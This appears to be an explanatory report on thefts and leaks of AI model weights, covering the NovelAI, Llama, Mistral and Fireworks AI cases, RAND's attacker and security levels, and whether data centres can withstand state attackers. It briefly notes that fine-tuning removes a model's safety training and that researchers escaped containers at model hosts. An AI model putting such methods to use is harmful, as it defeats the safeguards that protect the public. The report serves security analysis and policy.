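# Confirmed thefts of AI model weights, and whether AI data centres can withstand top-tier attackers

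## What model weights are and what counts as confirmed theft

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Developers store them as files, and anyone who has the files can run the model with suitable software and chips. Many frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, keep these files to themselves and sell access over the internet. A thief who copied the weights would get for free a model that may have cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Whether either statement holds depends on what counts as weights, theft and confirmation.

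The models discussed here are neural networks, large sets of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The trained model then uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, also counts "biases" as weights. Biases are further learned numbers that the network adds during its calculations.

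A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable hard drive but is a lot to send out of a network unnoticed, so RAND treats size as an advantage for the defender and expects it to grow. The model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, is far smaller, and an engineer can memorize it.

### Where copies exist and what a copy allows

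A developer usually has several copies of a model's weights. RAND considers five settings that need protection: the chip clusters that train the model, the research systems where staff adapt trained models, the servers that run it for the company's own employees, the servers that answer public requests, and the machines of separate organisations that run the model independently. If a developer rents its computing, a cloud company also holds the files. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, a practice she expected companies to scale back. Attackers can target any of these copies, and even strong protection for the main store does not protect a forgotten duplicate elsewhere.

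To use a stolen copy, a thief needs the architecture and enough computing power. RAND notes that the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In 2024, it estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief avoids the larger expense of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

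The thief can also use the model without its safeguards. Filters on the developer's servers screen requests and answers, and staff can cut off customers who misuse the service, but neither protection comes with the stolen file. Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a copy can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour it used to refuse. Bengio and colleagues describe the technique for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but it works just as well on stolen weights. They cite Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024), which describes removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes.

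The owner also cannot recall a stolen copy. A developer that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but someone who holds a separate copy can ignore the fix. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, similarly says that developers who publish their weights are less able to monitor use than companies that offer a model only through their own interface. It sees some room for legal remedies such as takedown requests when a model is large, because large models more often run in commercial data centres. Such remedies would do little against a state with its own data centres.

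The value of the theft is less clear. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. He also thinks the weights would reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model. He sees more value in misusing a model without safeguards, and in getting early possession of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If he is right, the most attractive target may be a model the public has never heard of, and outsiders would find its theft harder to notice.

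### Five events that go by the name of theft

Press reports apply the word "theft" to at least five different kinds of event. Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the owner's permission, either by breaking in or by abusing inside access. An intrusion, in which an outsider breaks into a computer system, becomes weight theft only if the intruder copies the weights, so reading a company's email does not count. In insider copying, an employee or contractor who already has access to the weights copies them without the owner's permission.

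A leak happens when someone who lawfully received the weights from their owner, perhaps a research partner or a paying customer, publishes them or passes them on. The result for the public can be the same as after a theft, since nobody can recall the file. But a leak is poor evidence about the strength of a data centre, because nobody had to defeat its defences.

In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model learns to imitate the original, often well enough to compete with it, but it has its own weights, and the owner's weight files are not taken. Sources differ on whether this counts as theft. RAND defines its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and includes distillation among the attacks it considers. Bengio and colleagues define distillation in their glossary simply as a form of training.

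The last of the five is unauthorised use without copying. For example, a criminal might obtain a customer's password and send requests to a model at the customer's expense. The criminal has stolen a service and may do harm with it, but the weights remain on the developer's servers, and changing the password cuts off the criminal's access.

Theft of know-how is also a separate kind of loss. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques behind a model, unlike its weights, are generally not a single digital object. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. Thiergart's example of poor security at a leading company is a theft of this kind, in which a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. The case is evidence of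 how well Google controlled its staff, but not direct evidence about the security of weights.

If a customer with a licence to run a model on its own machines reposts the file on a public website, this is a leak, because the customer held the file lawfully. The customer has still broken the licence, and the owner may well call it stealing. The people who then download the file have no permission either, but they neither broke in nor abused inside access, so their downloads are consequences of the leak. If an outsider hacks the customer and takes the file, that is weight theft, even though the developer's own systems were never touched. It is also theft if one of the developer's engineers posts the file, because permission to work on the weights inside the company does not include permission to take a copy away. An employee of the customer who posts the file has leaked it if the customer had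 lawfully given them the file, and stolen it if not.

### What the 2026 Safety Report claims

Both statements about weights and data centres appear in Box 3.1, in the section on open-weight models (section 3.4). Bengio and colleagues begin the box by naming "theft or leakage" as two separate ways closed weights can get out. They later write that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". That sentence covers only theft, so a leak would not contradict it.

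The Safety Report cites no source for that sentence, so a reader cannot trace the search behind it or see which candidate cases were rejected. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report, which lends the sentence some support because each company would be well placed to know of a theft of its own weights. However, a reviewer who knew of a secret theft might have kept quiet about it.

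The Safety Report came out in February 2026, but its statement describes the position in December 2025, so nothing that happened in 2026 can count against it. The report also covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks, and concentrates on risks at the frontier of capability. It would not cover a system that only classifies animal species. Small companies with generative models are a less clear case, because Bengio and colleagues count producing images among the tasks of general-purpose AI and use the image generator Midjourney as an example in the same section.

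They are more cautious about data centres, which they say "may be unable to withstand attacks from the most sophisticated and well-resourced actors". They do cite three sources for this claim, all from 2025: Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, an account of the company's safeguards; *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a technical paper by Rinberg and colleagues. RAND's 2024 study supports a different point in the Box, that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

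Bengio and colleagues also mention that leading AI companies have suffered other breaches, citing an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example. Their source is a US government review of the summer 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. In the terms above, this was an intrusion with no reported copying of weights.

### "Confirmed" and "publicly documented"

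The Box does not define "confirmed" or "publicly documented". A sensible test for "confirmed" is that the owner or custodian of the weights has acknowledged the theft, or a court or official inquiry has established it. A hacker's boast or a newspaper story that rests on unnamed officials is not enough. "Publicly documented" means that outsiders can also consult the acknowledgement or finding. A theft that a company reported to its government in confidence would therefore be confirmed but not public, while a widely reported accusation that the company denies is public but unconfirmed.

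Confirming a theft also requires finding that the intruders copied the weights. A company that admits intruders reached a server where weights were stored has confirmed only an intrusion, and if its logs are poor, it may be unable to tell whether the weights were copied.

An owner can sometimes recognise a stolen model from its behaviour. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase. The owner could then type the phrase into a suspect service and check the response. This works only if the thief lets other people use the model, so it would not detect a copy that a government ran in private.

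The number of cases depends on which of these conditions are applied. Bengio and colleagues apply all of them (theft rather than leak, a general-purpose frontier model, public confirmation, and a cut-off in December 2025) and find no cases. Dropping the frontier requirement could add the 2022 theft at NovelAI, a small company. Including leaks would also raise the number. In 2024, RAND wrote of "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a model among the best of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. A later cut-off would add the 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, in which criminals reached customers' unfinished models. Including distillation would raise the number further, but it would no longer be a count of copied weights.

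### Classes of attacker and levels of security

A data centre that keeps out amateurs may still be open to an intelligence service, so claims about its security need to specify the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes when they adapted the scheme to algorithmic know-how in July 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers at the top level more fully, as institutions with extensive resources, state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

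| Number | Attackers in the class (OC) | What a system at the level (SL) can probably thwart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random | Amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional hackers, and capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks | Most professional opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
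| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | The most capable states' institutions in their top-priority operations | Top-priority operations by those institutions |

The last two rows differ largely in effort. OC4 covers operations that, according to RAND, the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year. OC5 operations are rarer, and each has a dedicated team that tailors its research to a single target. The actors behind OC5 operations are the "most sophisticated and well-resourced actors" of Box 3.1, so the claim there is effectively that AI data centres may fall short of SL5. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment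 on security.

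## NovelAI, Llama and Mistral: weights made public without permission, 2022 to 2024

Between October 2022 and January 2024, people posted model weights from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral online without permission. The files from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, appeared after a break-in. Meta and Mistral, a French AI developer, had already given copies of their models to people outside the company, and the files appear to have spread from there. NovelAI's case is therefore the most likely of the three to count as weight theft, but that depends on what the company admitted.

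### NovelAI, October 2022

Anlatan, an American company that started in June 2021, runs NovelAI. Subscribers describe a scene, and the service writes a story or draws a picture, often in the style of Japanese animation. Anlatan made its first image models by taking Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator whose weights anyone could already download for free, and training it further on its own collection of pictures.

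In October 2022 Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, acknowledged a breach. According to novelai.dev, a Chinese-language user guide, the company said that some of its software and source code had leaked. According to the guide, this statement did not cover the image models, although their files were already circulating online. On that evidence alone, Anlatan had confirmed an intrusion and a loss of code, but only the people sharing the weights had claimed that those were taken too.

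Anlatan supplied the missing detail when it tried to get the files removed. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets a copyright owner send a website a notice asking it to take down unauthorised copies. Anlatan apparently sent two such notices to Google on 12 November 2022 about notebooks on Colab, a service that lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser. The company complained that the notebooks' owners were distributing "leaked checkpoint" files for NovelAI. A checkpoint is a file in which training software saves a model's weights, so these complaints were about the weights themselves.

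The text of the two complaints comes from an anonymous post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (the Japanese means "suspected copyright infringement"), which other users in the thread dismissed as spam. The poster gave reference numbers in Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. But even a genuine entry there wouldn't show whether Google acted on the complaint, since, according to Lumen, Google sends it copies of notices either way.

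A notice from Anlatan (2022) to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is firmer evidence. GitHub publishes the notices it processes, and this one is in its archive for 30 November 2022. Anlatan complained about a user whose pages linked to downloads of its software, and wrote that it had now caught this user twice distributing "our model and development code". The pages also contained a copy of "hydra", the code behind NovelAI's servers. Anlatan kept the original in a private repository, which it said the user had no permission to enter. It listed 23 further copies of the pages made by other users. The signatory swore under penalty of perjury that the information was accurate.

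Anlatan therefore confirmed that strangers had its model. In these notices it called the files "leaked" but did not explain how they had left the company, so the link to the October break-in is an inference, though one that needs few assumptions. NovelAI sold online access to its image models, and there is no sign that it had given the files to customers or partners, so they must have come from an intruder or from an insider who copied them without permission. Both count as weight theft. If the test is acknowledgement by the owner, the NovelAI case is a confirmed theft, three years before the Safety Report's cut-off.

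How the company first noticed is less clear. It told GitHub only that it had "received information" about the offending pages.

Outsiders quickly made the stolen model easy to use. Many people already ran Stable Diffusion at home through Stable-Diffusion-Webui, a free program whose main developer goes by AUTOMATIC. According to novelai.dev, AUTOMATIC responded to the leak by adding support for hypernetworks (small extra networks that adjust a model's output) so that the program could work with the leaked files. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, reportedly condemned this and accused AUTOMATIC of stealing code. AUTOMATIC denied the accusation.

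By 11 October the program had a setting that brought its pictures close to those of NovelAI's paid service. It could also start on a graphics card with four gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. On 19 October the guide warned that download links were failing and invited readers with spare capacity to provide backups. Removing individual links slowed the spread of the files but did not stop it, and six weeks later Anlatan was still sending notices.

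Anlatan itself eventually published the model. NovelAI's Hugging Face page describes it as the company's oldest anime model and offers the weights for research and personal use. The upload history dates the first files to 20 August, apparently in 2024. By then the model had little commercial value. According to NovelAI's documentation page *Image Generation Models*, the service has released several newer generations, and subscribers can no longer select the old one.

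It was still a theft despite the later release, because the company was selling the model in October 2022. But the release helps explain why a survey of AI risks might omit the case. NovelAI was a small company with a specialised version of someone else's public model, far from the frontier systems on which the Safety Report concentrates. Anyone could already use Stable Diffusion to do much of what the stolen files could do, which is probably the main reason for the omission.

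The case is also easy to overlook. NovelAI's public statement was about software and code, and the acknowledgement that others had its model is in an archive of copyright complaints. The technology press seems to have forgotten the case within months. Futurism's *Loose Lips*, an article about the Llama leak in March 2023, described that leak as probably the first time anyone had shared a proprietary AI before its owner officially released it, although NovelAI's model had spread online five months earlier.

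Wording may also have played a part. Anlatan described the files as "leaked", and the Safety Report's sentence covers only theft, so someone who took the company's word at face value could have classed the case as a leak. The NovelAI case contradicts the Safety Report's sentence if that sentence is read as covering all AI models, but not if it is read as covering only frontier developers.

The case is weak evidence either way about the security of data centres. Anlatan was sixteen months old, and the only place it identified as private was a code repository. Nobody had to get past a large, well-funded developer's protections to obtain the files.

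### Llama, March 2023

Meta's model was much closer to the frontier. LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI and now usually written Llama, came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, summarises its results on 20 standard tests. LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all of them. It also beat two large language models from Google's research laboratories, Chinchilla on all but one test and PaLM on all but two.

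On 24 February 2023, Meta offered Llama's weights to researchers at universities and other institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. In its announcement, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, Meta said it was releasing the weights because few researchers had the resources to train and run large language models, which held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Within days of the release, there were copies of the weights on many computers that Meta did not control.

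A week later someone put them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge Today dates the post to 3 March. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user named "llamanon" posted a torrent of the smallest and largest versions in a discussion of AI chatbots. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. At two bytes per weight, the smallest model would take up about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 130, small enough for a determined hobbyist to download.

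"Llamanon" was a pseudonym, and reporters could only guess how the person behind it got the model. Futurism thought the source was most likely someone to whom Meta had given early access, which would make this a leak. If a hacker had taken the file from an approved researcher's computer, it would have been weight theft. An applicant who lied about being a researcher would fall somewhere in between, having got permission by deception. Futurism's explanation needs the fewest assumptions, since the torrent appeared so soon after Meta began sending the model out, but it remains an inference.

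Meta did not need its own monitoring to discover the leak, because the torrent was public and journalists were soon asking about it. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta, in its reply to Motherboard, Vice's technology section, did not deny the leak and defended sharing models with researchers. Not denying the leak is weaker than admitting it, but Meta also sent requests to take the file down as its own property, which in effect acknowledged that the file was real. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said publicly that Meta was filing these requests.

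Meta could ask GitHub and Hugging Face to remove the copies of the model that users had quickly uploaded there, but the torrent had no operator to ask. Vice reported that 4chan members already claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

Vice called the Llama leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary model. The word "major" excludes the earlier NovelAI leak and the reported leak of Stable Diffusion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that someone reportedly leaked Stable Diffusion on 4chan before its planned release in August 2022, and that users of the board made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Stable Diffusion's developer was about to publish the weights anyway, whereas Meta had intended to keep some control over who could use Llama and lost that control within a week.

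The leak started an argument about whether companies should share powerful models at all, Guzman wrote in Fortune (*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, 2023). The argument reached the US Senate on 6 June, when the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the two senior members of a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment among the possible misuses. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get a copy.

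The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and blamed Meta's decisions more than the person who posted the file. They objected to Meta's choice to distribute the model in an "unrestrained and permissive manner", as quoted in ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. In their press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they wrote that the company's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". Their letter posed questions rather than reporting the findings of an inquiry, so it adds no evidence of how the file got out. If the senators were right, a would-be leaker only had to get an application approved, so the case is little evidence of how well Meta could defend against attackers.

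Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, while Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The experts in that article worried more about the senators than about the leak, because they feared Congress would now restrict the open sharing of models. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Meta still let companies build on the next version, Llama 2, and Mistral was one that did.

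### Mistral, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the files for an unannounced language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*). A link to the model also appeared on 4chan.

The model attracted attention because it performed well in users' tests. In most of them it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company had not released openly, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. An unknown developer was unlikely to have produced such a model alone, so users began to look for its real maker.

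Several people on Hugging Face pointed to miqu's prompt format as one clue to its origin. Before a chat model receives a question, software adds markers to show where the user's words begin and end. Developers choose their own markers and train their models on them, so a model tends to work best with its developer's format. The format was only weak evidence of miqu's origin, because anyone can train a model on another company's format.

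Users suspected that the model came from Mistral but disagreed about how it had got out. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that some thought Mistral had released it on purpose, since the company often published models with little or no announcement. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer. Gao's article also discusses the possibility that the files were Mistral Medium itself.

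Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on the social network X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old Mistral model. The users had named the right company, but any who thought they had Mistral Medium were wrong. According to a longer extract from the statement, which A_A, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, copied from VentureBeat, Mistral had wanted something to offer a few selected customers quickly, so it retrained Llama 2 as soon as it had the use of all its computers. That work ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

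Mensch said that the copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the file smaller but the model somewhat less accurate. Miqu had about 70 billion weights, which would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and 35 gigabytes at half a byte each. Even in this reduced form, the public copy competed with Mistral's best.

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model, such as a pattern in the weights or the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests. If the developer marks each customer's copy differently, it can also tell whose copy leaked. This could be how Mistral knew that the file came from an early customer, but Mensch did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether it had led the company to the source. Users had linked the file to Mistral without the watermark.

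Mistral reacted mildly. Mensch asked for credit in a Hugging Face discussion he titled "Might consider attribution". He ended his statement on X by saying that Mistral had made good progress since, and told readers to stay tuned. Mistral had, in his words, "distributed quite openly" the model and had already moved beyond it, so the company had less reason for alarm than a developer that lost its newest unreleased model would.

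On Mensch's account, this was a leak if the employee had lawful access to the file. The weak point was outside Mistral, which had chosen to put its weights on other firms' machines and had to rely on their staff. RAND's hesitation over whether to count this as a leak of a leading model is understandable, because Mistral regarded the model as old while outsiders ranked it just behind GPT-4.

### How the losses came to light

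All three companies responded to files that anyone could download. Publication alerted the companies and also let outsiders check what the files were, which a hacker's claim alone would not have done. Users could compare images from the NovelAI files with those from the paid service, and they could run the same tests on miqu and Mistral's known models. A denial would have been pointless once thousands of people had a working copy.

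The theft of NovelAI's weights was confirmed only because someone published them. According to users, the company's October statement was about software and code. The company mentioned the model only when complaining about people sharing it. If the intruder had kept the files private, outsiders would have known only that someone had broken into a small company's systems.

Meta's records could in principle have shown which applicants had received Llama, but not which of them had passed it on, because the copying happened on other people's computers. Mistral's watermark became useful only when the leaker posted the copy and the company could examine it. Mensch did not say when the employee had taken the copy, or whether Mistral knew of it before the upload. Someone could have held the copy without permission for any part of the four months after the model was finished.

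The people who posted these models wanted others to have them. A rival company or intelligence service that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the files private, so the owner would have to find the theft in its own logs or learn of it from an insider.

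## Fireworks AI: customers' unfinished models reached by criminals in 2026

In October 2026, intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. The following month, Fireworks acknowledged that the breach had affected "incomplete" model weights belonging to some of its customers. Unlike in the NovelAI, Llama and Mistral cases, outsiders have no files to examine, so nearly everything they know about the weights comes from Fireworks, which itself detected the misuse.

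### Why an inference provider holds other companies' weights

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. An inference provider runs models for other companies. A customer's software sends a question over the internet, and the provider sends back the model's answer. Bordeaux, who profiled Fireworks for Contrary Research, attributes the demand for inference to its cost, since a company trains a model only occasionally but pays for inference whenever someone uses the model.

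Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, including the legal technology firm Harvey, the productivity software company Notion and the coding tool maker Cursor. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. The service processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to a funding announcement on the website of OTPP, a Canadian pension fund.

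Many of the models that Fireworks runs are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The private ones are open-weight models that customers have trained further on their own data, such as past legal work or computer code. Fireworks AI's documentation describes a shared pool of machines on which customers can do this training. A provider of such a service may hold a customer's training data, copies of the weights saved partway through training, and the finished model. Although the provider can promise to delete questions after answering them, it needs a copy of the weights to run the model.

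The documentation also mentions LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper way to adapt a model. The customer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra weights that adjust the model's calculations. Anyone can download the original model, so a thief would need to steal only the extra weights, which often take up less than a hundredth of the space. RAND's point that large files are hard to smuggle out of a network therefore applies much less to models adapted this way.

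Fireworks spreads its work across eight cloud providers and does not own the chips, according to Sacra's market research page *Fireworks Cloud GPU Dependency*. A customer's weights may therefore be on machines owned by a company the customer has never dealt with.

### Two intrusions in October

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the company's two bulletins, reports that the intruder first reached "secrets" in the settings for customers' evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model's performance. These secrets included keys that let one program log in to another. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials.

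Fireworks AI published its first bulletin on 9 October, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). In it, the company said that the intruder had reached secrets in a limited number of accounts, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day they used that provider to get into the machines and run a program of their own (an "unauthorized workload"), which affected more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. According to 杨, Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

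Fireworks described both intrusions in an update on 9 November. By then it had brought in Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and notified law enforcement. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. As quoted, the person did not say whether any of the files held weights.

### What Fireworks acknowledged about the weights

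The November update added account and billing information to the list of losses. It also reported that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (as quoted by Claims Journal) for a limited set of accounts. David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

The two bulletins do not strictly contradict each other. When Fireworks wrote that it had no evidence of access to models, it had been investigating for three days. But customers who concluded from the first bulletin that their models were safe would have been wrong.

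Notion also received several versions of events. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives Notion's timeline. On 2 November, Fireworks reported access to a small dataset, which according to Notion held only synthetic test data. On 6 November it warned that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset. The exposed material included conversations between Notion's users and its AI assistant, although Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep them. Notion learned only from the investigation that Fireworks still had them. The owner of an adapted model would similarly have to rely on Fireworks to learn which copies existed and who had accessed them.

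Fireworks has not publicly identified the owners of the affected models. Uber, Cursor and Notion have each traced an incident to Fireworks, but none of the three is known to have lost a model. By their accounts, Uber lost drivers' licence data, Cursor lost records of its coding agents' work and the credentials they contained, and Notion lost conversations.

The word "incomplete" could mean that the files were checkpoints from unfinished training, and one saved near the end may work almost as well as the finished model. It could also mean that the intruder reached only some of the files that make up a model, which might be useless without the rest. 杨 takes the word to mean unfinished, which fits a company that trains models for its customers. The published accounts do not give the size of the models or how far their training had got.

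Reports also differ on which intrusion reached the weights. Bloomberg and David report that the early October breach reached the incomplete models, while Cornelißen and the Russian business magazine Инк report that the 24 October intrusion did. 杨 lists the affected data without separating the two intrusions. The early October version has somewhat better support because Bloomberg explicitly links the finding to the inquiry into that breach. Both versions could be right, since the second intrusion also affected customer data of a kind not specified in the quoted passages.

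The most important gap is that the reports leave unclear whether anyone copied the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, first writes that the criminals stole "AI-specific data", but later that they "gained access" to datasets and other data related to AI. 杨 mentions illegal access in one place and data getting out in another. The press quotes Fireworks as referring to "impact", which covers both access and theft.

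Uber and Cursor linked later break-ins to credentials that Fireworks held, so someone clearly took keys. This does not show whether they also took weights, because an intruder can copy a key by reading it but has to transfer weights as files. If Fireworks kept network logs, they might show such a transfer, although a small LoRA file would be easier to miss than a whole model.

Fireworks held the weights for their owners, so an admission from it alone would be enough to confirm a theft. It has admitted that intruders reached weights, not just a server where weights were stored, but it has not said that they took a copy. The case is therefore a confirmed intrusion that reached model weights, and a possible but unconfirmed weight theft.

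Even a confirmed theft would come too late to contradict the Safety Report's statement, but it would matter for later editions. NovelAI's stolen model made pictures, whereas some of Fireworks's customers adapt general-purpose language models for business use. Whether the theft of such a model counted would depend on how strictly later editions applied the report's focus on frontier models.

### The likely motive

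Fireworks said that evidence linked the early October incident to a criminal group that sells stolen access to large language models. According to Claims Journal, the company gave no information about who was responsible for the second incident. Some other reports attribute both incidents to the group, which the Bloomberg account does not support.

Security specialists call this trade "LLMjacking", after "large language model" (LLM). A criminal obtains a company's key to an AI service and sells access to other people, while the company gets the bill. Greig cites Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, which saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others.

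This is unauthorised use of a model without copying it. The victim pays for the chips, so the criminals avoid the cost disadvantage that Banerjee saw in selling access to a stolen model.

The group was therefore probably looking for keys and reached the weights along the way. That would fit the first intrusion, which began with the secrets in customers' evaluation jobs. But this motive is what Fireworks believes, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Criminals looking for keys could still keep a valuable model if they found one. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports that it was unclear whether anyone had sold or leaked the stolen information.

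### How customers found out

The breach also affected Fireworks' customers. On 7 October, someone used credentials held by Fireworks to read Uber's data. The credentials were valid, so Uber's alerts did not go off, and Uber learned of the problem only when Fireworks told it two days later. Uber reported the loss to several state attorneys general in November and told TechCrunch that the provider was Fireworks.

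Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. An attacker used other credentials in those records to tamper with an extension, a small add-on program, that Cursor distributed to its users. The altered version was available for about 11 hours on 29 October. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents, although each company points to Fireworks.

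Stealing personal data or altering software affects people outside the two companies, who may complain or have to be warned. Copying a model need not affect outsiders, so if the intruder had taken only weights, the owners would probably have depended entirely on Fireworks to notice the theft and tell them.

### What the case says about defence against criminals

A system at RAND's security level SL3 should probably stop even major criminal groups. If Fireworks is right about who was behind the first intrusion, its defences fell short of that level in at least one part of its systems. The second intrusion is harder to rate against RAND's levels because the attacker is unknown, but it shows that a provider can be vulnerable through its suppliers.

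The repairs also suggest that the intruders did not face especially strong defences. According to 杨, Fireworks replaced affected credentials, removed unneeded access rights from accounts, restricted the routes between its systems and improved its logs. It also temporarily turned off some of the tools customers use to upload and download datasets, and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. Most of these are standard measures against ordinary criminals, and none requires the special hardware or secure buildings that might be needed against an intelligence service.

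Researchers found similar weaknesses at other providers two years before the Fireworks breach. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), researchers from the security company Wiz describe how they got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run models for others. They uploaded malicious models and then escaped from their containers, the software partitions that separate customers' programs on a shared machine. From there they could reach other customers' private models and data. This was a test rather than a theft, and the companies fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

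By 2026, criminals were more interested in such services. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a review of the first half of the year, found that attackers were taking a serious interest in AI infrastructure and that groups were using stolen credentials months after the original theft. In October, according to Cornelißen, Wiz described a wave of attacks on AI development platforms, including Fireworks. Wiz sells cloud security and so has an interest in stressing the danger, but the disclosures by Fireworks and its customers support its general point.

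A state's intelligence service could have broken in by the same route as these intruders, so it is very unlikely that Fireworks could have withstood a top-tier attacker in October 2026. That conclusion applies to any weights stored on the affected machines, however valuable, but not necessarily to the data centres of frontier developers, which may have much stronger defences.

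## Break-ins and insider theft at leading companies with no reported loss of weights

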